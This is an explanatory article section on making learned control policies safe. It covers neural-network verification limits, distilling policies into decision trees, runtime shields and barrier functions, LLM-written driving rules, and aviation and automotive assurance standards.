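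### How large a network the tools can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest for verification tools, with benchmarks ranging from small test networks with about 100 parameters to an image classifier with 138 million. The distilled network defender described earlier has 64,910 parameters, well within that range, but size is only a rough guide to difficulty. In one set of 60,000 checks on image classifiers trained to be provably robust, the leading tool failed to finish 5% of the checks within 1,000 seconds each, and 14% of those on the hardest network.

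The number and kind of inputs also affect how hard a policy is to check. The competition's safety certificates for control tasks involve only two to six state variables. A policy that takes camera images as input is harder to check, partly because nobody can precisely define which images show a cliff.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. The winner had one such answer and the fourth-placed tool had 94. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so an output proved to be just within a limit can fall outside it. An engineer can leave a margin around the limit and confirm important results with a second tool.

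### Turning the network into a decision tree

If a network is too hard to verify, engineers can train a decision tree to copy it. The tree applies a series of simple tests, such as whether the door is less than two metres away, and each path ends in one action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes VIPER, a method for extracting trees that engineers can check for stability, robustness and correctness.

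A decision tree can perform much worse than the network it copies. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), which limited trees to a size of 1,024, the network's reward on a simulated running robot was 8,898 and the tree's was 5,023. The two were about equal on Mountain Car, and the tree did better on one lunar-landing task.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, copied the network policies of groups of five to seven simulated drones into decision trees. The trees had about 1,800 decision points each and matched the networks on 97.9% of decisions. If mismatches were independent, a 200-step episode would have a 99% chance of at least one. The model check therefore applies to the trees, and the only evidence for extending it to the networks comes from simulation, where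 the two sets of results differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. If the trees themselves were deployed, the check would apply directly to the deployed policy.

Even the result for the trees isn't a strict guarantee, because the model estimates the behaviour of neighbouring drones from simulated flights. With seven drones, the estimated chance of a collision was 0.41%, below the limit of 1%. Adding the paper's worst-case error of 1.68 percentage points brings the total to about 2.1%, which is over the limit, although the paper describes it as well below.

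### Guards that act at runtime

A runtime guard checks or overrides the policy's actions after deployment. It can be much simpler than the policy because it only has to detect danger, not do the task well.

| Guard | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Shield, which replaces forbidden actions | The machine takes only allowed actions | The list of allowed actions is correct and never empty |
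| Projection, which picks the nearest allowed action | The same, with the smallest possible change | The same, and a sensible measure of distance between actions |
| Control barrier function, which limits how fast the machine approaches danger | The machine stays inside a safe region | An accurate model of motion, and brakes or motors strong enough to obey the limit |
| Monitor with a simpler backup controller | The system stays within the limits proved for the backup | The switch happens while the backup can still recover |

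All four also assume that the sensors report the situation correctly.

A shield has to check further ahead than the next step. A car at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If a wall is 30 metres away, a crash is already unavoidable, but a shield that checks only the next tenth of a second finds no collision and lets the car continue. The shield must forbid any action that would leave the car unable to stop in time.

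Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, use projection in a method called RLPD-GX. The learner proposes an action a, and the guard executes

a_exec = the allowed action a′ that minimises ‖a′ − a‖²

If the allowed steering range is −0.3 to 0.3 and the policy proposes 0.8, the car steers at 0.3, the nearest allowed value. With discrete actions, the designer has to define "nearest", because action 3 is not necessarily more similar to action 4 than to action 7.

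Cai and colleagues prove that learning with the guard converges to the best values possible under the given rule, assuming that the rule exists and that every state has at least one allowed action. The published version is titled *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL* (Cai, Zhang and Wang, 2026), but the proof does not show that the rule prevents accidents, so the system's safety depends on the rule.

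A control barrier function h assigns each state a number that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its boundary. The guard allows only actions that satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − κ) h(current state), with κ between 0 and 1

Suppose h is the distance to a wall and κ = 0.2. A slow robot 5 metres away may approach by at most 1 metre in the next step, and at 1 metre away by at most 20 centimetres, so the distance never becomes negative. For the car, h should be the distance minus the stopping distance, because a car 30 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second is already outside the safe region.

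A backup controller might only brake in a straight line, which is easy to analyse. The monitor must allow for its own delay. If it takes 0.2 seconds to detect a problem and switch, the car travels another 4 metres, so the switch has to begin at least 44 metres from the wall. Stopping can also be unsafe, for instance in a motorway lane.

### Why the guard may have to stay

A learner trained with a guard may be dangerous without it, like the drone that broke its flight limits after its filter was removed. RLPD-GX illustrates how this can happen. Its training records contain only the actions that the guard executed, so they don't include unsafe actions or their consequences. Its value estimates also assume that future actions will be allowed ones, but the policy update considers every action, including unsafe ones.

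The learner has to estimate the value of a blocked action from other situations, as it did with the guide that always opened the locked door. If moving forward was useful elsewhere, training may push the policy towards stepping off a cliff. This does no harm while the guard works. An engineer who plans to remove the guard should first train the policy without it in a simulator, where falls are harmless, and then repeat the guidance-off tests.

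If the guard stays, the engineer should log how often it intervenes. A sudden rise may mean that the surroundings have changed or a sensor is failing.

### Rules that a language model wrote in advance

A language model can also help build a guard before deployment. In *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Azarafza, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues (2026) do this for a simulated car, using language models offline in two ways. GPT-5.2 reads summaries of training episodes and recommends changes to the reward, which a person checks before retraining. Claude wrote more than a thousand driving rules, such as slowing down in heavy rain, and the team kept about 100 that the simulator could carry out.

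While the car drives, four software agents assess safety, the surroundings, the route and comfort. The safety agent divides the distance to an obstacle by the closing speed and treats a result under 1.5 seconds as an emergency. A central program combines the agents' recommendations, giving safety the most weight. The safety or surroundings agent can overrule the others if it recommends stopping with high confidence. Small PPO policies or conventional controllers then steer and set the speed.

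The language model's first revision of the reward made driving worse. Its penalties were so large that the car made less progress and no longer completed any runs successfully. After two more revisions, the typical distance from the lane centre was about 20% smaller than with the original reward, and the car spent more steps driving through curves. These results cover only curve steering during training. Azarafza and colleagues do not report whether the rules or the safety agent reduce collisions.

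Their published formulas show why such rules need checking. If an obstacle is closer than the emergency braking distance, the collision risk becomes at least 0.9, but a safe stop requires a risk above 0.9. With a risk of exactly 0.9 and no other problems, the overall score is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which triggers only "degraded operation". A separate emergency check might still stop the car, but engineers should not have to rely on it. The rules can also conflict with good driving, as when one triggers an emergency stop because the car is following another too closely, which could cause a collision from behind.

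In an earlier experiment, Gross and Spieker (*Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, 2024) used model checking to find the states where a cleaning robot's policy led directly to a safety violation. They had GPT-4 suggest other actions for those states, then checked the policy again. The chance of running out of energy fell from 60.3% to 40.6%. But only about three-quarters of the 44 explanations they reviewed were correct, and in one test with a different prompt format, the suggestions raised the chance of the robot wrongly standing idle from 2.3% to 5.0%.

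Each rule therefore needs a precise condition and action that software can test. A program can check all 4,950 pairs among 100 rules for situations where two rules require incompatible actions. The engineer should then verify the policy again with the rules in place and test how often the rules trigger when nothing is wrong. Errors in the language model's rules remain after the model is removed, as do reward errors that the policy has already learned.

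### What assurance rules ask of a frozen policy

Aviation authorities consider a frozen model easier to assess but still require evidence that it is safe. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that finish learning before approval and stay fixed in operation. The agency expects developers to define the operating conditions, justify the training data, and verify both the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft. The guidance covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later, so it doesn't give a complete route to approval for the policies described here. The US Federal Aviation Administration's non-binding 2024 roadmap for AI safety also separates fixed "learned" systems from "learning" systems, which keep changing.

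Ladner and colleagues describe an example from Collins Aerospace of the evidence a developer might provide. The networks in the example estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. The tools are meant to prove that small changes in the sensor readings don't change the estimate too much, that it moves in the right direction as the readings change, and that it stays within an expected range under given conditions.

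ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars, applies to software even if it is frozen. Developers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. The resulting level, from A to D, determines how strict the development process must be. Azarafza and colleagues label their safety agent with level D, the strictest, but their labels are design assumptions, not certifications. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI components, including their training data and monitoring in use.

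Regulators and standards bodies are still developing these documents, so developers should confirm which editions apply before planning their evidence. If they later retrain the policy or change a rule, they must work out which proofs and tests still apply.
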